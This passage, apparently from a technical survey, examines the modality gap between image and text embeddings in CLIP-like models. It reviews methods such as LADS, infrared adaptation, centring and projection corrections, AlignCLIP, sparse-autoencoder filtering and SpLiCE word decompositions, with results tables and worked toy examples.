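The 34.5 is CLIP's score before fine-tuning and the 36.0 is its score after, so the 36.0 should be compared with 42.3. Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's final layer with a random one that outputs at most 128 dimensions instead of 512, and trained it on COCO alone, which probably explains their lower score. The studies may also differ in $\lambda$. The 34.5 is close to the original result for $\lambda = 3$ and more than twice the one for $\lambda = 1$. Mixed embeddings did not reliably improve the score either. After fine-tuning on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, they scored 38.9, against 40.8 for ordinary fine-tuning.

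The higher scores more likely come from the more even spread of embeddings, or the better match between individual images and captions, than from a smaller modality gap. Fahim and colleagues' extra terms did bring the image and text means closer together, but a constant gap should hardly affect SIMAT, because it cancels in the text difference and the search then compares the shifted image only with other images. When Oh and colleagues moved CLIP's embeddings along the gap vector without any training, the score went from 34.5 to 34.6, although they tried only small shifts. A different remedy is to restrict the arithmetic to features that images and texts share.

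### Painting embeddings without paintings

Shifted embeddings can also serve as training data. *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) introduces LADS, a method that can train a bird classifier to work on both photographs and paintings when the only training images are labelled photographs. LADS trains a small network $f$ to move photograph embeddings to where painting embeddings should be. It then trains an ordinary linear classifier on the original and moved embeddings together. At test time, the classifier receives unmodified image embeddings.

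The network has two losses. The first compares the movement of each image $x_i$ with a text contrast for its species $y_i$:

$$L_{\text{direction}} = \sum_i \Big[1 - \cos\big(f(x_i) - x_i,\ t(\text{painting of } y_i) - t(\text{photo of } y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The second requires CLIP's zero-shot classifier to recognise the species from the moved embedding. Dunlap and colleagues tested each loss alone on the paintings and on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the usual background for its type of bird:

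| Training of the linear classifier (accuracy in %) | Bird photographs | Bird paintings | Waterbirds, usual background | Waterbirds, swapped background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings only | 85.9 | 64.3 | 97.8 | 62.3 |
| Plus moved embeddings, direction loss only | 83.9 | 53.7 | 98.7 | 59.3 |
| Plus moved embeddings, class loss only | 85.9 | 64.6 | 98.1 | 59.4 |
| Plus moved embeddings, both losses | 86.1 | 66.2 | 98.1 | 71.8 |

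Using both losses raised accuracy by about 2 points on paintings and 9.5 on swapped backgrounds. With the direction loss alone, accuracy on paintings fell more than 10 points below that of a classifier trained without moved embeddings. The nearest neighbour was a painting for 89% of the moved embeddings, but was of the right species for only 37%.

The direction loss may explain this, because it is zero for a step of any length in the right direction. If the network takes very long steps, the text contrast outweighs the original image, and different birds end up in nearly the same place. This matches the researchers' observation that the moved embeddings had little variety. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a short, fixed step in the same direction would lose the species.

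The text contrast also explains only part of the gain on Waterbirds. The normal prompts described a bird "on forest" and "on water". When the researchers replaced these places with a disco and the Supreme Court, accuracy on swapped backgrounds was still 67.8%, compared with 62.3% for the plain classifier. With meaningless phrases, it fell to 56.2%. The plain classifier's accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the benefit of the disco prompts is uncertain.

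LADS depends on CLIP recognising both the classes and the change of domain. When the researchers tried to extend a classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, CLIP identified which set a digit came from only about 20% of the time. LADS reached 52.0% accuracy on the house numbers, while zero-shot CLIP with adapted prompts reached 57.3%.

### From infrared to visible

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TMT*, used a text difference to adapt CLIP to infrared images, which are rare in its training data. They had about 70,000 uncaptioned pairs of infrared and visible images of the same scenes. They wrote one general description of infrared imaging and one of visible imaging, covering properties such as colour, contrast and texture. They then subtracted the embedding of the infrared description from that of the visible one and rescaled the result to length 1, which gave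 a fixed direction $d$.

During training, the method adds $0.3d$ to the infrared encoder's embedding $x$. The main loss pulls the sum towards CLIP's embedding of the matching visible-light image. Another loss uses feedback from a frozen image generator to help the encoder keep visual detail. Training updates only the infrared encoder. After training, the method drops the shift and compares the encoder's output directly with text.

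Zero-shot accuracy averaged 48.92% over four infrared datasets that supplied no training images. A control trained on the same pairs to match infrared embeddings directly to visible ones reached 43.52%, but it also lacked the generator's feedback, so the 5.4-point difference overstates the effect of the text direction. With both losses kept and only the shift removed, accuracy was 46.18%, so the shift contributed 2.7 points.

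Wang and colleagues also replaced the text direction with others. In the table, retrieval is the percentage of searches between infrared images and captions that had the right match among the top 20 results:

| Direction added during training | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed text descriptions | 48.9 | 38.3 |
| "an image of visible" minus "an image of infrared" | 46.6 | 37.3 |
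| Mean visible image minus mean infrared image | 46.4 | 35.3 |
| None | 46.2 | 34.1 |
| Random (average of three) | 46.1 | 36.9 |
| Detailed text descriptions, reversed | 40.2 | 33.1 |

The direction of the shift matters, since reversing it lowered classification performance by 6 points compared with no shift. But the image-derived direction was hardly better than a random one. This is surprising, because the image-derived direction measures the average change from infrared to visible embeddings. The text direction is only supposed to approximate that change, so the measured version should have worked at least as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image-derived direction also captures peculiarities of the training scenes and of how CLIP handles infrared images.

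The comparison may also favour the detailed descriptions, which a language model drafted and the researchers selected and refined by hand for this purpose. The step size of 0.3 gave the best classification result for the text direction on the same four datasets, and another size might have suited the image-derived direction better. With a step of 0.5, the text direction scored 45.4%, lower than with no shift.

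Some of the gain could also come from vocabulary that the test prompts share with the description of infrared imaging. If $x + 0.3d$ matches the visible embedding during training, then $x$ alone is shifted towards that description, and the class prompts also mentioned infrared features such as thermal contrast. Repeating the comparison with plain class names would test this.

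## Correcting for the modality gap

In the toy space, adding the embedding of "a man" to an image embedding gave a vector halfway between the images and the texts. Several corrections are meant to prevent such problems by removing the difference between the modalities, either by adjusting finished embeddings or by retraining the encoders. All of them reduce the modality gap on at least one measure, but their effects on accuracy range from clear gains to an average loss of 15 percentage points.

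### Shifting, centring and deleting

The simplest corrections need only the mean embeddings and the gap vector $g$. Liang and colleagues moved the image embeddings $x$ and the text embeddings $y$ towards each other:

$$x' = x - \alpha g, \qquad y' = y + \alpha g.$$

The two means coincide at $\alpha = 0.5$, and also when only the image embeddings are shifted, by the whole of $g$. Centring moves both means to the origin. Projection removes each embedding's component along the gap direction $\hat g = g/\|g\|$. A cruder projection sets to zero the few coordinates in which the image and text means differ most.

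For the two doctors in the toy space, $g = (-0.2, 0, 2)$, and the corrections have these effects:

| Correction | Formula | Image of the woman doctor | Text: "female doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.8, −0.4, 1) | (1, −0.5, −1) |
| Shift both means to the midpoint | $x - g/2$, $y + g/2$ | (0.9, −0.4, 0) | (0.9, −0.5, 0) |
| Centre each modality | $x - \bar x$, $y - \bar y$ | (0, −0.4, 0) | (0, −0.5, 0) |
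| Delete the gap direction | $z - (z\cdot\hat g)\,\hat g$ | (0.89, −0.4, 0.09) | (0.89, −0.5, 0.09) |
| Delete the modality coordinate | $z_3 = 0$ | (0.8, −0.4, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0) |

Centring also removed the doctor coordinate, because every picture and caption in this small sample was about a doctor. The means should therefore come from a varied collection. Projection, unlike a shift, deletes the small variation that real embeddings have along the gap.

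Deleting coordinates has the weakest record. The idea is to remove the ones that most separate the modalities, since two coordinates are enough to separate them in CLIP. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Schrodi and colleagues tried this, a large gap remained and performance fell, even on tasks that compare images with text. The deleted coordinates probably also contain content that the two modalities share.

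### Unequal gains across classes

A shift that treats all images alike can still favour some classes over others. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, expanded the score of an image for class $c$, with text embedding $t_c$, after both modalities have moved:

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g) = x\cdot t_c + \alpha\, x\cdot g - \alpha\, g\cdot t_c - \alpha^2\|g\|^2.$$

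For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class, but the third adds $\alpha b_c$ to each class's score, where $b_c = -g\cdot t_c$, regardless of how well the class fits the image. If two classes have $b_c$ values of 0.40 and 0.30, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ the first class's score rises by 0.05 relative to the second's for every image, which is enough to change many predictions. This bias comes from moving the images. Moving only the text adds the same amount, $\alpha\,x\cdot g$, to every class's score, so it cannot change a prediction until the model rescales the vectors to length 1.

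Sato and colleagues tested the shift on ten image datasets, with rescaling. At $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy fell by 15.1 points on average, and predictions became concentrated in a few classes, which they call prediction-level hubness. At the strengths with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong, and the five most common wrong answers in each dataset accounted for 67% of these on average. (Two of the datasets have only ten classes, which raises this figure.) Classes with higher $b_c$ generally gained more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. When they subtracted $\alpha b_c$ from the shifted scores, predictions spread out again and accuracy partly recovered on most datasets. This is good evidence that the bias causes at least some of the damage.

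Small shifts improved accuracy. At the best strengths, they changed 3,487 predictions from wrong to right and 1,556 from right to wrong. As the shift grew, accuracy rose and then fell while the distance between the means shrank steadily, so that distance is a poor guide to accuracy. Larger models had the same problem, and the biggest CLIP model tested lost 10.5 points on average at $\alpha = 0.5$.

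Centring also changes class scores, but more usefully. Before rescaling, its only class-dependent effect is to subtract $\bar x\cdot t_c$, the average score of class $c$ over all images. This removes the advantage of a class that scores highly for every image. It should help when the classes are about equally common and can hurt when they are not. In Sato and colleagues' tests, the effect of centring ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on flowers to a gain of 4.1 points on satellite images.

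### The same correction in different tasks

Sharma and Saxena compared four corrections in CLIP and SigLIP models on three tasks: zero-shot classification, ordinary retrieval and mixed retrieval. In ordinary retrieval, the query is an image and the collection holds captions, or the reverse. In mixed retrieval, the collection holds both images and captions, and the right answer is the query's partner in the other modality. Retrieval scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right item ranks near the top.

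| Correction (change in points) | Classification | Ordinary retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's mean along the gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Delete the gap direction and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Centre each modality | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

Rescaling after projection roughly doubled the loss in ordinary retrieval and quadrupled it in classification. If an embedding of length 1 has a coordinate $b$ along the gap direction, its length after projection is $\sqrt{1-b^2}$. For $b = 0.6$ this is 0.8, so rescaling raises all its scores by 25%. For $b = 0.4$ the increase is 9%. In the original space, a caption with a large gap coordinate has lower scores, because images and captions in CLIP have coordinates of opposite sign along the gap. Projection removes this effect, and rescaling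 then raises the scores of these captions more than those of captions with smaller gap coordinates.

Sharma and Saxena largely undid the harm by raising each candidate's length in the formula to a power that they predicted from the average geometry of the two modalities. This adjustment raised the ordinary retrieval score from 70.7 to 84.4, slightly below the 85.1 achieved without any correction. Rescaling may also explain much of the 15-point loss that Sato and colleagues found, although the two teams used different datasets and models.

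The gap is the main obstacle in mixed retrieval, where the candidates include both images and captions. Without correction, models rank nearly every item in the query's own modality above its match in the other, so a caption query returns other captions before the matching image. In a larger set of tests, the score was 0.02 without correction, 21.6 after deleting the gap direction and 24.2 after centring. Deleting a random direction changed nothing. In ordinary retrieval, all the candidates have the same modality, so a constant difference between modalities cannot affect their order.

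Closing the gap may also make retrieval more stable. Chowers and colleagues proved that small changes to the embeddings alter retrieval results more often as the gap grows. They also describe a post-processing step for embeddings that takes little compute and improves stability with hardly any loss of accuracy. Their tests with real disturbances, such as rephrased text and numbers stored at lower precision, are preliminary.

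Narrowing the gap also appears to help classifiers that combine images and text. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, joined the embedding of each image, such as a chest X-ray, to the embedding of its accompanying text, such as the X-ray report, and trained a linear classifier on the result. They tried different shift strengths with four models on four medical and four general datasets. Closing part of the gap consistently improved the classifier, but closing all of it sometimes worked slightly less well than closing part of it. The shift alone should not matter, because a linear classifier's bias term can offset any constant shift. The improvement more likely came from the rescaling after the shift, or from easier training once the means were smaller.

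### Retraining the encoders

A shift cannot correct differences in shape between the two sets of embeddings. *The Geometry of Compromise* therefore distinguishes two gaps. The centroid gap is the distance between the two sets' means, and the distribution gap is the shortfall in cosine similarity between matched pairs that remains after centring. Reducing the distribution gap requires moving individual image and caption embeddings closer together, and several teams have changed CLIP's training to do this.

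An early example is AlignCLIP, which Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, trained from scratch on 12 million image-caption pairs. It uses one Transformer and one final layer for both modalities. It also adds a loss term that pushes images away from each other:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{d_{ij}\,x_i\cdot x_j/\tau}}.$$

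This term is small only when each image is closer to its own caption than to other images. The factor $d_{ij}$ is small when a separate language model rates the two images' captions as similar, so the term pushes images with similar content apart less.

| Model trained on the same data | Average cosine of COCO pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
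| Shared encoder only | 0.62 | 32.1 | 26.4 |
| AlignCLIP | 0.67 | 32.8 | 36.5 |

AlignCLIP has a smaller modality gap and better accuracy than ordinary CLIP, but the smaller gap may not be the reason for the better accuracy. Sharing the encoder produced most of the change in cosine similarity, yet accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell. The large gain on CIFAR-100 came with the extra loss term, which also gives the model information from a language model that ordinary CLIP lacks.

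*The Geometry of Compromise* extends this idea to an existing CLIP model. Its loss pushes images and wrong captions apart slightly less strongly. It compares images with other images, as AlignCLIP does, and also compares captions with other captions. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the strength of the new loss, which increases gradually during training on about 3 million image-caption pairs.

| Model | Distribution gap | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Right caption ranked first (%) | Clustering | Captioning |
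|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.685 | 62.6 | 53.4 | 0.318 | 21.0 |
| CLIP with centring | 0.685 | 60.2 | 43.7 | 0.306 | 22.7 |
| Retrained, strength 0.05 | 0.554 | 57.8 | 48.6 | 0.385 | 25.4 |
| Retrained, strength 0.5 | 0.441 | 54.9 | 45.5 | 0.516 | 33.0 |

The clustering column measures how well an algorithm sorts a mixture of images and texts by subject, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect sort. For captioning, the researchers trained a decoder only on text embeddings, gave it image embeddings, and scored its captions with CIDEr. Clustering and captioning improved as the distribution gap shrank, while classification and retrieval got worse. Some of the loss could come from training on a much smaller dataset than CLIP's, but ImageNet accuracy kept falling as the strength increased, from 60.9% at 0.01 to 52.6% at 0.9.

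Among the retrained models, the distribution gap predicted captioning scores almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.986$), better than the average cosine distance between uncentred pairs ($R^2 = 0.691$). However, these models were all trained with one method at different strengths, so many other properties that change steadily with strength would also fit the scores.

The case for a smaller gap is clearer for grouping embeddings by subject than for ranking them. If the gap shifts image embeddings by $+g/2$ and caption embeddings by $-g/2$ from the centre of their subject, it adds $\|g\|^2/4$, or about 0.17 for CLIP, to each squared distance from that centre. This makes the groups wider and harder to separate, although each image's own caption can still rank first.

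*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and tests it with another loss. One term pulls each image and its caption together, and another spreads the midpoints of the pairs over the sphere. On COCO, the distance between the image and text means fell from 0.47 to 0.03, and a clustering score out of 100 rose from 13.0 to 23.6. Retrieval fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. Ordinary CLIP training with a fixed temperature also cut the distance, to 0.12, but left the clustering score at 13.0. So on this dataset, bringing the means together was not enough to improve clustering, and the closer match between individual pairs probably mattered more.

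### Removing features found in only one modality

Dhimoïla and colleagues leave the encoders unchanged and break each embedding into many learned features, so that they can remove those that belong to only one modality. For this they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an embedding from a few active features out of a large set. If $D_k$ is the vector for feature $k$ and $z_k$ is its activation, the rebuilt embedding is

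$$\hat x = \sum_k z_k D_k.$$

Ordinary sparse autoencoders often learn features that respond only to images or only to text, even for models trained to match the two. Dhimoïla and colleagues counter this with what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. The energy of a feature is its average squared activation, and a concept that both modalities share should have equal energy in each:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_k(\text{image})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z_k(\text{text})^2\big].$$

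The starting assumption is that a feature for rabbits, for example, is as strong on average in photographs as in captions. This could fail for things that photographs often show but captions seldom mention, such as the sky.

To apply it, they add an alignment term to the usual loss. For a batch of $b$ pairs,

$$L = L_{\text{rebuild}} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(z(\text{image}_i),\, z(\text{caption}_i)\big).$$

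The extra term is stricter than an equal-energy requirement, because it rewards the network for using the same features for an image and its own caption. Its weight $\beta$ is about 0.0001. Much smaller weights have almost no effect, and above 0.001 the network starts to satisfy the term trivially by learning features that are active for every input.

This term might create shared features where none exist. A test of this used artificial data whose true features were known. When the data contained no shared features, the ordinary and aligned autoencoders recovered the true activations about equally well, with match scores of 0.83 and 0.81. When shared features did exist, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52, which was better but still far from perfect.

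They then trained aligned autoencoders for six models: two sizes of CLIP, two sizes of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2. Each autoencoder learned from a million embeddings of web data and used 20 active features per embedding. A feature counted as shared if images supplied between 5% and 95% of its energy. Most features were close to 0, 50 or 100%, so even this wide range should include few features that draw mainly on one modality.

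The strongest single-modality features were near copies of one another, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and no two were active at once. Together they act like a constant offset, which is the part of the gap that centring removes. Other single-modality features were more specific, such as those for badly cropped pictures or for text full of names.

The correction keeps only the shared features:

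$$\tilde x = \sum_{k\ \text{shared}} z_k D_k.$$

After this filtering, the image and text distributions nearly merged, whereas shifting the means left them well apart. Dhimoïla and colleagues also proved that filtering preserves rankings if the image-only and text-only parts are at right angles, since those parts then add nothing to the dot product of an image and a text. In practice, the share of correct first matches fell by about 2 percentage points or less in five models but by 12.5 in the smaller CLIP model. Each search had only 256 candidates, so the losses could be larger with more candidates.

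### From a ruby to a sapphire

Filtering is especially relevant to embedding arithmetic. In an example from Dhimoïla and colleagues, combining a picture of a ruby with the text "is not red but blue" should lead to a picture of a sapphire. Adding the whole text embedding also adds features that only text has, so the sum resembles neither an image nor a text. They add only the text's shared features and leave the image's own features in place. In the toy space, this would reduce "a man" from $(0, 0.5, -1)$ to $(0, 0.5, 0)$. Adding it to the image of the woman gives $(0.8, 0.1, 1)$, which still has the modality coordinate of an image.

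They measured the effect on FashionIQ, a dataset in which each query combines a photograph of a garment with a sentence describing a change. They tested how well a simple classifier could distinguish the queries from embeddings of the target images, using the distance to the tenth-nearest target. The out-of-distribution score is the classifier's accuracy, and 0.5 would mean that it could not distinguish the queries from real images. Retrieval is the average of the success rates for finding the right garment in the top 10 and top 50 results.

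| Model | Out-of-distribution score, whole text | Out-of-distribution score, filtered text | Retrieval, whole text (%) | Retrieval, filtered text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.77 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| CLIP, larger | 0.95 | 0.76 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.86 | 0.68 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 0.87 | 0.72 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| SigLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 78.7 | 79.8 |

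Filtering moved the queries much closer to real images in all six models, although the paper's appendix gives 0.63 instead of 0.77 for the first. Retrieval improved by less than 2 points. A search can succeed even when the query is far from every image, as long as the right garment is closer than the others. Filtering should matter more when the shifted embedding has to resemble a real one, for example as training data or as input to an image generator.

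The comparison does not show how much of the improvement requires an autoencoder. Centring the sentence, or using a text contrast such as "a blue stone" minus "a red stone", would also remove the constant text component, but the researchers tested neither. They acknowledge that their method works on reconstructions, not on the original embeddings. The reconstructions capture only 74 to 89% of the variance, and the rest could contain details that a user wants to keep.

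### Choosing a correction

Centring is useful for scoring images, mainly when the direction comes from a single prompt, because a contrast between text prompts already ranks images without it. Centring also puts the average image at zero along any direction. For a classifier with many classes, it can raise or lower accuracy by several points, so it is worth checking on labelled images first.

Filtering is suitable for shifting an image embedding along a concept direction, provided that only the text vector is filtered and the image keeps its own features. If the edit can be written as two matching prompts, the difference between their text embeddings is a better first attempt because it takes much less work.

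Deleting the gap direction and then rescaling suits neither purpose, because it distorts scores and would also remove the image component from a shifted embedding. Deleting coordinates is also unsuitable for both, because it seems to remove shared content without closing the gap. Retrained encoders are better for clustering and captioning, but these studies did not test whether the encoders' text directions match image directions better than CLIP's do.

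## Writing an image embedding as a sparse sum of words

Centring lets a researcher compare an image with one word at a time. SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024) writes the whole image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings, such as 0.6 "dog" plus 0.4 "snow". A researcher can add up each word's weights over a dataset to look for bias, or delete a word and rebuild the embedding without it.

### From an image to a list of weights

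The method has five steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. They dropped entries whose embeddings had a cosine above 0.9 with another entry.
2. Embed every entry with CLIP's text encoder, subtract the mean of the vocabulary and rescale to length 1. This gives a vector $c_j$ for each word $j$.
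3. Embed the image, subtract the mean image embedding $\bar x$ (estimated on COCO) and rescale to length 1. Call the result $z$.
4. Find the weights $w_j$ that solve the problem below.
5. Add up the weighted word vectors, rescale the sum to length 1, add $\bar x$ back and rescale again.

The fourth step is

$$\min_{w_j \ge 0}\ \Big\|z - \sum_j w_j c_j\Big\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the image and the weighted sum. The second is a penalty on the total weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Statisticians call this a lasso problem. Penalising the number of nonzero weights would be more direct, but would require searching a vast number of word combinations. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list, and values of about 0.2 to 0.3 typically left 5 to 20 words per image.

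The weights cannot be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the rebuilt embeddings were slightly closer to the originals, but the words matched human captions less well. Words with negative weights often named things that were not in the picture.

### Three words by hand

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "dog", "puppy" and "snow", and the centred image of a dog in snow is $z = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$. At the best weights, every word in use satisfies

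$$c_j\cdot\Big(z - \sum_k w_k c_k\Big) = \lambda,$$

and every word with zero weight has a value of at most $\lambda$ on the left. The expression in brackets is the part of the image that the weighted sum leaves unexplained.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the solution uses only "dog" and "snow". Their vectors are at right angles, so each weight is the word's similarity to the image minus $\lambda$, which gives 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "snow". The unexplained part of the image embedding is $(0.2,\ 0,\ 0.2)$. Its dot product with "puppy" is 0.16, which is below 0.2, so the weight on "puppy" stays at zero.

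| Word | Vector | Similarity to the image | Weight | Weight if "dog" is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | – |
| puppy | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.44 |
| snow | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The weighted sum is $(0.6,\ 0,\ 0.4)$, which has a cosine of 0.998 with the image. With $\lambda = 0.7$, only "dog" would remain, with a weight of 0.1, and the cosine would fall to 0.8.

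The table also shows how a decomposition differs from a list of similarity scores. "Puppy" is more similar to the image than "snow" is, but its weight is zero because "dog" already accounts for nearly everything "puppy" shares with the image. A zero weight therefore doesn't mean that a concept is absent from the image, since a near-synonym may have taken its place. Similarity scores have the opposite problem, because every near-synonym of a matching word also scores highly. However, removing "dog" from the vocabulary raises the weight of "puppy" to 0.44 without changing its similarity score.

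### Five assumptions

Bhalla and colleagues treat an image as a set of concepts in various amounts, plus incidental details such as lighting. They proved that a short, exact decomposition into words exists if

- each image contains few of all the possible concepts,
- incidental details do not affect the embedding,
- both encoders are linear in the amounts of the concepts,
- an image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding, and
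- the embedding of a single word represents its concept.

If image embeddings are linear in concepts, each one is a sum with one vector per concept, and the sum is short when the image contains few concepts. If image and text embeddings are also aligned, a word's vector can replace the image vector for the same concept. The researchers present these conditions as sufficient and do not expect them to hold exactly.

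The SpLiCE paper supports the first condition with linguistic studies in which people describe an object with at most about 20 properties, but an embedding could contain much more than a human description. The second condition conflicts with some of SpLiCE's output. One photograph's list includes "macro shot" and another's includes "blackandwhite bw", so CLIP does encode how a picture was taken. Counting such properties as concepts would satisfy the second condition, but an image would then contain more concepts, which makes the first condition harder to meet.

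Linearity is only approximate, as the test with two pictures pasted into one showed.

Raw image and text embeddings are clearly not aligned, because of the modality gap. Centring partly corrects this, and results without it were worse on accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions. Centring also seems to remove little content. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the mean image embedding, they got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which apply to photographs in general. But matching the means does not align individual pairs, so the embeddings of an image and its caption still differ considerably after centring.

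The last condition is doubtful too, since Trager and colleagues' ideal words generally differ from the embeddings of the actual words.

### Reconstruction and accuracy

More words always allow a closer fit, but short lists fit poorly. Embeddings rebuilt from real words often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from 15,000 random vectors. These cosines also overstate the fit, because the last step adds back the mean image embedding. Two images in this model have an average cosine of about 0.3, which implies that the mean alone has a cosine of about 0.55 with a typical image.

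Real words did much better than random vectors at zero-shot classification. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the lists capture the meaning of an image and omit non-semantic noise. The comparison with random vectors is good evidence that the words carry relevant information, but it doesn't show that the rest is noise. A zero-shot classifier uses only directions that come from text, so its accuracy doesn't reflect the loss of visual information outside those directions. The success of Radford and colleagues' linear probes shows that image embeddings contain plenty of such information.

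Bhalla and colleagues also trained probes and found almost no loss in accuracy. On MIT-States, accuracy was 88.3% with both the original embeddings and just four words per image. The identical scores suggest that the task was too easy to reveal what the short lists leave out.

Later comparisons found larger losses in zero-shot accuracy. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues tested SpLiCE on ImageNet in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026). *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* tested it on five datasets, using the official code with default settings. The second study split each dataset's classes into two groups and reported the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is lower than the ordinary average when the accuracies differ.

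| Dataset | Study | CLIP (%) | SpLiCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, 10 kinds of object | Bhalla and colleagues | 96 | 96 |
| SUN397, scenes | Bhalla and colleagues | 67 | 66 |
| Caltech101, objects | Bhalla and colleagues | 90 | 86 |
| VOC 2007, objects | Bhalla and colleagues | 92 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Peirone and colleagues | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet | *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* | 53.0 | 30.0 |
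| Places365, scenes | *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| CUB, bird species | *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* | 47.4 | 7.0 |

The first four rows use lists of 20 to 35 words. The studies used different encoders and possibly different list lengths, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The pattern still makes sense, because common words are enough to tell a ship from a horse but not one species of sparrow from another. SpLiCE matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 55.2% with 512 nonzero weights, as many as the embedding has coordinates, but a list of 512 words is far too long to serve as a description.

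Retrieval also gets worse. In Peirone and colleagues' tests on COCO, the share of images whose own caption ranked first fell from 51.9% to 32.3%.

### When the vocabulary lacks the right word

Bhalla and colleagues found that many ImageNet classes, such as "red-breasted merganser", can't be described well in one or two common words. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. This helps a user who already knows the classes, but the vocabulary then contains the correct answers, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence of how SpLiCE would describe an unfamiliar collection of images.

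The source of the words matters less than their number and range. A vocabulary of 10,000 words from COCO captions performed almost the same as one of the same size from LAION. Cutting either to 5,000 words lowered zero-shot accuracy but didn't change the cosine similarity. A concept list written by a language model did significantly worse on both measures.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the reconstruction error of any fixed vocabulary. If no weighted sums of the words come within a distance $\delta$ of the true concepts, the total error over a set of images is at least $\delta$ times a number that measures how strongly the images vary along the least prominent concept. The theorem allows any number of words and any weights, including negative ones, so 15,000 words almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, which makes both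 $\delta$ and the lower limit zero. SpLiCE's errors come mainly from using few words and only positive weights.

Sums with positive weights can produce only some of the vectors in the embedding space. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, call the set of vectors that a dictionary can produce this way its concept cone. If an image's embedding lies outside the cone, the method returns the nearest combination in the cone, whether or not the words make sense.

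A word can also fit an image's embedding well but misdescribe the image. Suppose we add "husky" to the three-word vocabulary, with the vector $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$ because most huskies in the training photographs stood in snow. For the same image, "husky" gets a weight of 0.8, while "dog" and "snow" both drop to zero, because using one word incurs a smaller penalty than using two. If the dog is a labrador, "husky" is wrong even though it fits the embedding very well.

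Something similar may explain why Bhalla and colleagues found "doll" among the top seven words for ImageNet's kimono class, although all the pictures showed real people. They attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions of its training images. Odd words can also be correct, such as "benefit", which ranked fifth for face powder because it is a cosmetics brand that appears in the photographs.

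In a user study with 20 correctly classified ImageNet images, participants rated SpLiCE's top six words as more relevant to the image and more informative than the explanations from two earlier methods. This shows that people find the words plausible, but it doesn't show that CLIP uses them.

### Finding bias and deleting a concept

Errors on single images matter less when a researcher averages the weights over a whole class. In CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Bhalla and colleagues found "bra" and "swimwear" among the ten strongest words for "woman". The only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed bikinis, underwear or partial undress. "Lilac flowers" also stood out in the weights for the monarch butterfly class, and nearly half of that class's validation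 images contained purple flowers.

On the Waterbirds training set, "bamboo" was the strongest word for landbirds, with an average weight of 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. On the balanced test set, its average weight was 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds. These checks needed no background or clothing labels, but someone still had to look at the images to confirm the findings.

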